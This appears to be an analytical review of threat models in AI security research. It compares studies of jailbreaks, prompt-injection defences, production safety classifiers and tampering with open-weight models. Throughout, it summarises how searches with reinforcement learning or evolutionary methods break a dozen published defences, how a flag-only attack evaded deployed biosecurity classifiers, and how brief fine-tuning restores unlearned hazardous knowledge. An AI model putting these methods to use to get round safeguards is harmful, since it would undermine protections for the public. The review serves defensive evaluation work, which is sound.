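| Jailbreak: Xu and colleagues | Queries and replies; no internals, training data or system prompt | Not specified | Attacker writes the query | One submission; other models may help to write it |
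| Jailbreak: *SoK*, May 2026, black-box attacker | Queries and replies; may use surrogate models | Learns from refusals | Attacker writes the query | Repeated attempts; limit not specified |
| Prompt injection: *PIDS-Bench* | Supplies inputs to a detector | None; no feedback | None used | Fixed inputs, no revision |
| Prompt injection: Hofer and colleagues | Text that the agent reads; also the weights in white-box tests | Full knowledge of prompt templates and tools | Either the exact request or a range of possible requests | Repeated attempts; one method sees a score, the reply and tool calls after each |
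| Corpus poisoning: Lu and colleagues | Adds documents; cannot edit or delete others; never queries the system | No defence tested | Exact question | One document per question |
| Corpus poisoning: Jiao and colleagues | Adds documents; knows the retriever's parameters but not the answering model's weights | Main tests use existing attacks; separate tests use adaptive ones | Exact question | Five documents per question |
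| Backdoor: 32 papers compared by Grosse and colleagues | Changes training data | Not part of the comparison | Attacker submits the input with the trigger, except in 10 papers | 10–30% of training data in 20 papers, less than 10% in 12 |
| Open-weight: *SoK*, May 2026, white-box attacker | Parameters, gradients and architecture; no fine-tuning or pre-filled replies | Not specified | Attacker writes the query | Not specified |
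| Open-weight: Chen and colleagues | Full access to the model | Searches against model and filter together | Attacker writes the query | 100 or 500 search steps |

The studies measure the attacker's budget in prompts, documents, shares of a dataset or steps of a search. No formula converts one of these units into another, so nobody can say whether five planted documents are a larger budget than 150 queries without knowing what each requires of the attacker. In control evaluations, where the AI model itself plays the adversary, the results also depend on how much information about the defence the evaluators assume it has.

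### "Black-box" and "realistic"

Researchers complained about the labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" before chatbots became common. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues collected conflicting definitions from papers on fooling classifiers. Co and colleagues gave their white-box attacker the training data, while Shan and colleagues withheld it from theirs. Hui and colleagues described nearly the same attacker as Shan's but called it grey-box. Suya and colleagues wrote, in a single sentence, that their black-box attacker had no access to the target model and had "API access to the target model".

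Part of the problem is that authors who call an attack "white-box" or "black-box" don't say which parts of the system the label covers. An attacker might know everything about a model but nothing about the software that prepares its inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues recommended dropping these labels and stating, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero and whether the attacker can read the component, change it or only query it. Few of the studies above follow that advice, although the threat model in *ToxicRAG* comes close.

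Studies use "realistic" to describe different levels of attacker access. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* calls black-box access the most realistic scenario for commercial applications, and associates white-box access with open-source models, insiders and leaks. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots run by language models, calls black-box attacks the most practical, but also describes the grey-box attacker as "highly realistic" because a skilled person can gain partial knowledge from public interfaces or by reverse engineering.

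Xu and colleagues use the phrase "realistic black-box threat model" for an attacker who doesn't have the system prompt and submits each request once. Real chat users can often extract the system prompt, and they can rephrase a request after a refusal. The assumption makes sense in an attack paper, where "realistic" means that the attack requires very little from the attacker. But a developer who tested a product against the same attacker and called the test realistic would wrongly suggest that real attackers are no stronger.

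### Do real attackers compute gradients?

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and companies including Meta, argues that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which is rarely a mathematical attack on the model. Its title refers to a dispute about whether security research was studying the right attackers. Academics were developing attacks that used a model's gradients, while companies reported that their attackers mostly guessed.

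Their evidence came partly from practice. In slides from February 2023, they report searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that involved gradients. They then examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a closer look at a few of the others found tricks that had been familiar for decades. Because the company only examined pages that left the detector uncertain, it would have missed any page optimised so well that the detector confidently passed it. They acknowledge in the slides that the claim in the title is unproven, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

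Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. Attack papers typically counted queries instead. A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector showed how query counts can mislead. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners put in several times as much working time, with two people working for 42 days compared with one person for 12 days.

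Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who worked with AI what outsiders could access. They compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could access the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders could access the training data and submit inputs, as most backdoors require | 4.7% |
| Outsiders could access the model and submit inputs (white-box attacks at the time of use) | 4.1% |
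| Outsiders could submit inputs without having the model (black-box attacks) | 34.6% |

They concluded that research was "often too generous with the attacker", though every type of attack they studied was possible somewhere. Their comparison of query budgets is less convincing. The attacks in eight of eleven black-box papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8 per cent of respondents reported a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 100 queries also works where queries are unlimited, and about 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100. The figures for training data have a similar weakness, because an attacker who cannot reach a company's dataset may still be able to change the public websites it came from. Among respondents whose data was closed to outsiders, a tenth took more than three quarters of it from public sources.

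The survey also covers few chatbots. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Many of the respondents' systems were internal models that outsiders could not query, whereas companies that offer public assistants want strangers to use them.

Since then, researchers have used the "real attackers" argument mainly to question expensive defences. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many threats are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify the cost of making a model robust. It also identifies cases where robustness is necessary, and calls for benchmarks with threat models closer to real use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect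 intruders on computer networks, where attackers cannot access the model's gradients and the detectors are not designed for outsiders to query.

An attacker without gradients can make random changes, see which ones help and keep the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats this as the same kind of search as GCG, with random choices in place of gradients. If that is right, evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is a poor guide to whether they will find the weaknesses that gradients reveal, because they may only need more time. Hofer and colleagues' result with random search suggests that the delay may sometimes be small.

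For language models, the 2022 argument still describes attackers' methods fairly well, but it gives less reason for reassurance. Most of the attacks in the May 2026 review work without gradients, and many consist of ordinary persuasive writing, which fits the claim that attackers prefer simple tactics. But the argument was reassuring partly because good guesses took skilled people weeks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, language models do the guessing, so the human labour that Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to count may no longer be the main cost.

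## Experiments on query access, scores and knowledge of the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The designers had typically tested their defences with old attack strings, or with general attack programs that used little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and searched for longer.

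### Twelve defences under attack

The defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret, such as a hidden word that the model should still repeat if nobody has tampered with its input.

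Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: the weights and gradients, queries that return the model's probabilities as well as its text, and queries that return only text. They searched for attacks in four ways. The first method followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the scores of its attempts. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, and the fourth was a contest in which people wrote the attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work, and did not run every method at every level of access. The study is therefore much better evidence that the defences fail than of how much each level of access helps an attacker.

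Against RPO, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time and gradient-based attacks 96 per cent, so using gradients gave no advantage. Reinforcement learning attacks also succeeded 100 per cent of the time against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the user's, such as labelling spam instead of judging sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence.

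Nasr and colleagues ran the evolutionary search against the other eight defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works through emails, bookings and messages that may contain planted text. They used 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, allowed up to 800 queries per pair, and counted a success if any attempt worked. One of the defences, MetaSecAlign, is a model retrained from Llama 3.3 70B. Its designers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for the benchmark's fixed attack, but the search succeeded in 96 per cent of the pairs. The table gives results for the other seven defences on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search results on OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini.

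| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Median queries to first success, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
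| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

The search succeeded more often than the fixed attack partly because it had hundreds of attempts, while the fixed attack is a single template. The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, since the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of cases.

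Nasr and colleagues report the rise from 1 per cent to above 95 per cent mentioned earlier for both Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but both figures depend on the model. The 1 per cent comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, on which the fixed attack succeeded only 5 per cent of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30 to 28 per cent, so even the static test gave little reason to credit the defence. The figure of above 95 per cent does not hold for GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the success rates on that model too.

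PIGuard was the most resistant detector, at 71 per cent on Gemini. But the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74 per cent without it. A company would probably have to loosen a detector that interferes this much with ordinary tasks, and nobody knows how resistant it would then be.

### What scores and knowledge added

The tests of MELON, a defence, provide the only direct comparison of an informed and an uninformed attacker. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. The attacker is not supposed to know about the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacking model was told nothing about MELON, and 95 per cent of the time when it had full knowledge of the paper and the code.

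Knowledge of the defence cut the attacker's failure rate from 24 to 5 per cent. That is a large gain, but a developer who relied on the attacker's ignorance would still have stopped only 24 per cent of attacks, and anyone can read the MELON paper. The comparison covers one defence on one model, so it is weak evidence of how much such knowledge would help attackers elsewhere.

In the tests against detectors, the search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. A deployed product might show neither. Scores help an attacker because they show when a failed attempt came closer, and *SoK*, the 2026 review of jailbreaks, gives this kind of feedback as a reason that attacks using it search efficiently. Nasr and colleagues didn't repeat the search with the scores hidden, so the 71 per cent for PIGuard and the 90 per cent for Model Armor apply to an attacker with more feedback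 than many customers would have. Hiding the scores would not have stopped every attacker, since the contestants, who watched the agent and not the detector's scores, also got past the detectors hundreds of times.

In their reinforcement-learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues scored attempts partly by the probability the target model assigned to the forbidden output, which an attacker who sees only text can't calculate. They also gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The 100 per cent success rate against Circuit Breakers was therefore achieved with both advantages, and it doesn't show how well a chat user would have done.

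Nasr and colleagues did not measure the effects of two other privileges that matter in practice: reading the system prompt and pre-filling the model's reply. Some programming interfaces have allowed pre-filling and chat windows generally don't, so a chat-window result could understate what a developer with an account can do, though these studies don't show by how much.

### Five hundred people

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell contestants that a defence might be present. But contestants otherwise had far more information than an attacker sending an email would. They knew the user's task, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded.

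Human attackers beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

This compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. So the gap between the search's 69 per cent and the contestants' combined 100 per cent is probably due more to the number of people trying than to any human talent that programs lack. Nasr and colleagues say that several independent runs of the search would probably have done better.

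Individual submissions usually failed. With Spotlighting in place, the share that succeeded ranged from 0.4 per cent on GPT-5 Mini to 43.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower without Spotlighting, at 28.8 per cent, more likely because the challenges drew different entrants with different amounts of practice than because the defence made the model more vulnerable. The contest tables show a success rate of 0.0 per cent for some pairs of model and defence, possibly because the contest required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, whereas the headline results count only the attacker's. From the same contest, a company could report 0.4 per cent by counting submissions or 100 per cent by counting scenarios.

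### How much the attacker may spend

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, and they treat the difficulty of breaking it as a separate question. Cryptographers make the same assumption when they call a cipher secure only if it withstands every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power.

One objection is that real security depends largely on the resources an attack takes and the risk of getting caught. A bank vault that takes two days to drill is useful if guards come round every hour. Clymer and colleagues' model of delay rests on the same idea. Developers also count detection among their defences. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model) that lists account-level signals, monitoring and enforcement alongside the model's own training.

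Nasr and colleagues anticipate the point about how much computation an attack needs. They say their assumption still allows for defences that rely on computational difficulty, because many real mechanisms are safe only as long as breaking them takes more computation than anyone has. A few days on rented processors is far less computation than that. They also grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they call for research into how efficiently attacks like theirs could run.

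The reply is convincing about computing power but doesn't address detection. Computing speed doesn't affect whether a company notices 800 suspicious queries from one account. The detection part of the objection applies mainly to hosted services.

For these 12 defences, the dispute over query budgets matters less than one might expect. A limit of 200 queries would have changed the results little, though a limit of five would have changed them a lot. On Gemini, half of the successful searches had succeeded within 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200, which a patient person could type in an afternoon.

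Developers have started to use large amounts of computing power to attack their own systems. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 29,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for a full day.

### Tests of production classifiers

Production safeguards are harder to beat than most of the 12 defences, and the attacker's budget matters much more against them. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read conversations and block those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a seven-day public test in early 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking an early version for rewards of up to $15,000. Four people got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

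*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later tests of four designs. The last-generation system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The "exchange" classifier reads the input and output together. The two-stage system sends only suspicious conversations to its stronger classifier. The production system does the same, but its first stage reads the model's internal activations, which takes little compute.

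The testers were bounty hunters who could query the protected model through its API. For the last two systems, Anthropic also gave them sample questions and the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight target questions at least half as well as an unprotected model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

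| System | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The production system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. The jailbreak counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it is the most robust of the four. If testers find high-risk jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate per query, a system exactly as weak as the two-stage one would show one or none in 198,000 queries about 48 per cent of the time, and a system as weak as the last generation would do so about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between campaigns. Later testers had extra help, which should have made their job easier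 and so counts in the newer systems' favour.

The same paper has a more important result in a footnote than in the table. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters had found none in half a million queries, which makes this an example of the search gap.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, then showed how far an attacker can get with almost no feedback. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each query, with no scores, probabilities or gradients. In November 2025 they ran it against the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse and the input classifier that does the same for GPT-5.

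| Target | Queries | Cost of queries | Average score on harmful questions | Best of 50 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with simple follow-up prompting | 39.9%, or 80.4% with follow-up |
| GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the required technical detail the answers contained, and the averages leave out empty replies. Without the attack, both systems scored zero. The attack also worked on questions it had not been trained on, so it counts as universal. It defeated only the classifiers, so Davies and colleagues used a human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals.

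Classifiers deployed later did not stop the attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) tested various jailbreaks on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using 25 harmful biology prompts and Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. This attack evaded the classifier 92 to 100 per cent of the time and reduced the models' performance by less than 5 per cent. Such a small loss is unusual. Cunningham and colleagues had found that two earlier jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent, making the model less useful to an attacker.

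Hiding a classifier's scores does not make it safe. It probably forces the attacker to send far more queries, although Davies and colleagues didn't run a version with scores for comparison, and those queries are easy to notice. The attack ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and Davies and colleagues say that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access. If the classifier had flagged half of the 660,000 queries, and Anthropic closed each account at its hundredth flag, the attacker would have used up 3,300 accounts. (The flag rate and the ban threshold are invented, since the real ones aren't public.) Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that companies look for patterns across many queries, because judging each conversation separately won't be enough.

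The $330 is also misleading because developing the method took months, and experienced research engineers who tried to rebuild it from the published paper found that it needed a lot of further work. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, and the experiment doesn't show that such people can now get through. But they could reuse a universal jailbreak finished by a more capable group, so a company relying on bans has to catch an attack's developer before the work is finished, or find and block the text once it spreads.

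### How long experts need

AISI also measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the older system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. On the newer system, it took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

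Much of that progress is limited to the topics companies worry about most. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that publishes only the first figure makes the model look about thirty times harder to jailbreak than it is for other harmful requests. AISI also reports that open-weight models, which give attackers more access, are jailbroken very quickly.

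These hours are not comparable with the bounty hunters' 1,736. AISI's testers are specialists, and at least with Anthropic's models they have had classifier scores and unprotected versions to work with. The bounty figure is the total time of many people of mixed skill who could only send queries. Nobody has measured how the two kinds of hours convert, so seven hours of AISI's time might equal hundreds of an ordinary attacker's, or an ordinary attacker might never succeed.

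Tests of OpenAI's models in 2026 raise the same difficulty. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that these included tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and no equivalent figure exists for the updated ones.

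With GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The security company Penligent, summarising the system card, says that the testers found some within hours but had "extensive grey-box access". Because of that access, the result doesn't show how long a customer would need. It is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of automated search, which evidently left jailbreaks for well-informed people to find.

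OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model alone, without the classifiers that customers also face. The results probably overstate how often a customer would succeed, but they are relevant to an attacker who has already got past the classifiers, as Davies and colleagues did. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI's attacking models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Astra refuses far more of these prompts than its predecessors do, but some of that lead comes from using prompts designed to break the older models.

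The other test is more informative. Attackers converse with Astra and adjust to its answers over a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports the result for each number of attempts, so a reader can find the result for a casual user who tries once or a determined one who keeps going. The attackers also differ from those OpenAI used in training, which makes the improvement over earlier models more credible. The results don't reflect account bans, which might end a real attacker's attempts early.

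## Experiments on attackers who hold the weights

Refusal training is the only protection around a hosted model that stays with a copy of the weights. Attackers can undo it so cheaply that researchers have turned to the harder problem of releasing a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

### How an attacker alters a model

A model has weights, which stay fixed while it runs, and activations, which are the temporary numbers it produces while processing a text. An attacker with the weights can change either.

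Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on example text. In each round, called a step, the attacker's program runs some of the text through the model, calculates which small change to each weight would make the model more likely to produce that text, and applies the changes. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. A version called LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

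An attacker can change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, for example to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. Researchers also count pruning as tampering. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least, and it sometimes removes the effects of safety training too.

An attacker can alter some closed models without holding a copy of the weights, because some companies offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the company adjusts the weights on its own computers. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

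### Sixty-five models trained to forget

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, compared prompting with tampering on the same models. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and used eight "unlearning" methods to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 versions.

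To measure the knowledge left in the models, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. They then tested every model against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

The most successful method was representation rerouting, which trains a model to scramble its activations when a hazardous topic comes up. Rerouting lowered the model's score from 0.70 to 0.26, barely better than guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 0.28, recovering about 5 per cent of the loss, so a tester who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, recovering about 91 per cent.

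| Model | WMDP-Bio score, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

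TAR was the only one of the eight methods that resisted tampering, and it did so by severely degrading the model. The TAR model had a conversation score of 0.12 and often struggled to write fluently, so no developer would want to release it.

The tampering also took little compute. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning on 64 passages raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Those passages came from biology papers without hazardous content, so the model can't have learned the hazardous answers from them. Unlearning must have left most of the knowledge in place and made it harder to reach. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50. Their version of GCG, the gradient-guided prompt search, ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times and recovered much less.

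### Can tampering stand in for prompts nobody has tried?

These results apply directly to open-weight models, and Che and colleagues also propose using them for closed ones. A developer can fine-tune its own model and treat the result as a pessimistic guess at what future prompts might achieve, since it can't test prompts that nobody has invented yet.

To check this, they ran two fine-tuning attacks on each model, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, and compared the better one with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed private prompt attacks that most of the research team could not access, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65.

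A success rate of 60 out of 65 is weak support for a general rule. Even if the 65 models were independent samples, five exceptions would be compatible with a true exception rate anywhere from about 3 to 17 per cent. The models are far from independent, since all of them descend from one 8-billion-parameter model and most are successive snapshots of the same eight training runs. The original Llama, which isn't among the 65, is another exception, because the best prompt raised its score to 0.75 and the best tampering attack only to 0.71.

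The comparison also depends on how good the prompts were. Each of the five prompt attacks used the same text for every question and had no follow-up turns, so a patient chat user could be more effective. With different prompts from AISI, the number of exceptions rose from one to five. Longer conversations or a larger search might produce more.

A second experiment covered nine published versions of the same Llama model. Eight had extra training to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to how companies protect closed models. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models from one family are too few to show whether a model that resists one kind of attack also resists the other.

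Even if fine-tuning always set an upper limit, it could be a poor guide to which closed model is safer. In the table, RMU does better than representation rerouting against tampering (0.57 versus 0.66) but worse against prompts (0.34 versus 0.28). A company that kept its weights private but chose its defence by the tampering result would pick RMU, which is more vulnerable to chat users' prompts. The tampering test also leaves out the classifiers and bans used with a hosted model.

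Combining tampering results with prompt results improves predictions of a model's worst result under prompting. Using four attacks as predictors, Che and colleagues made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual worst result when they used only prompt attacks, and 0.83 when they could include tampering. That supports fine-tuning as an extra test for closed models. If thorough fine-tuning brings out nothing dangerous, a developer has some reason to worry less about undiscovered prompts. After a dangerous result, though, the developer still doesn't know how hard it would be to get the same thing through a chat window.

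### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing earlier open-weight models, developers mostly reported how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these refusal rates describe only the model as released, which attackers can change. Their team at OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model, before its release in August 2025.

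One of their tests shows how misleading refusals can be. It asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 per cent. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning the model scored higher than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues assume a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data, but who can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers. They first rewarded compliance until refusals fell to nearly zero, which did not reduce the model's general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology, with a web browser and expert data, and for cybersecurity, with a terminal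 and 264 practice hacking challenges.

OpenAI compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, so "below o3" describes OpenAI's internal results better than the outside ones.

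Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so the attacker had no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. All the models scored zero on simulated networks unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live network would probably set off alarms.

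The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They show what one very capable team achieved, but Wallace and colleagues say others might do better because their own training data was small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. A team with a seven-figure budget can also miss attacks, for the same reason that a white-box tester can.

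### Comparing a tuned model with untuned rivals

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If another open-weight model is just as capable, publishing gpt-oss gives attackers little they don't already have. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and concluded that it might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do.

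They did not fine-tune the rivals, however. A real attacker could have tuned DeepSeek's model as easily as OpenAI's. Let *G* and *R* be the measured scores of gpt-oss and its best rival, and let *G*\* and *R*\* be the scores that the best attacker could get from each. The marginal capability is *G*\* − *R*\*, and the study measured

*G* − *R* = (*G*\* − *R*\*) + (*R*\* − *R*) − (*G*\* − *G*).

The second term on the right is the performance the rival would have gained from tuning, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was. The third term is the performance OpenAI failed to get out of its own model, which has the opposite effect. OpenAI put great effort into gpt-oss and none into tuning the rivals, so the comparison probably overstates the marginal risk. On SecureBio's tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. If tuning would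 have given DeepSeek 4 points, most of that difference would disappear.

This error is on the cautious side for a company deciding whether to release gpt-oss, so it strengthens OpenAI's case. The error would go the other way if a developer tested its own model as released but heavily tuned its rivals' models, making its release look safer than it was.

The comparison with o3 has a different problem. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. This is a sensible way to judge how dangerous a capability is, but the scores don't reflect that OpenAI could monitor o3's customers and close their accounts, which makes a downloaded model with the same score more useful to an attacker.

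Marginal risk can also stay small while total risk grows. Suppose each of ten releases scores 3 points higher than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully say its release adds little, but together the releases raise the best open model's score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

### Filtering the training data

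Fine-tuning quickly restores suppressed knowledge because the model still has it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to keep models from learning about hazardous biology at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents on that subject.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. More than 90 per cent of documents pass without being flagged. The strictest version of the filter discards every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checks the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and keeps the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

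The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and the unlearned models described above often failed after one step.

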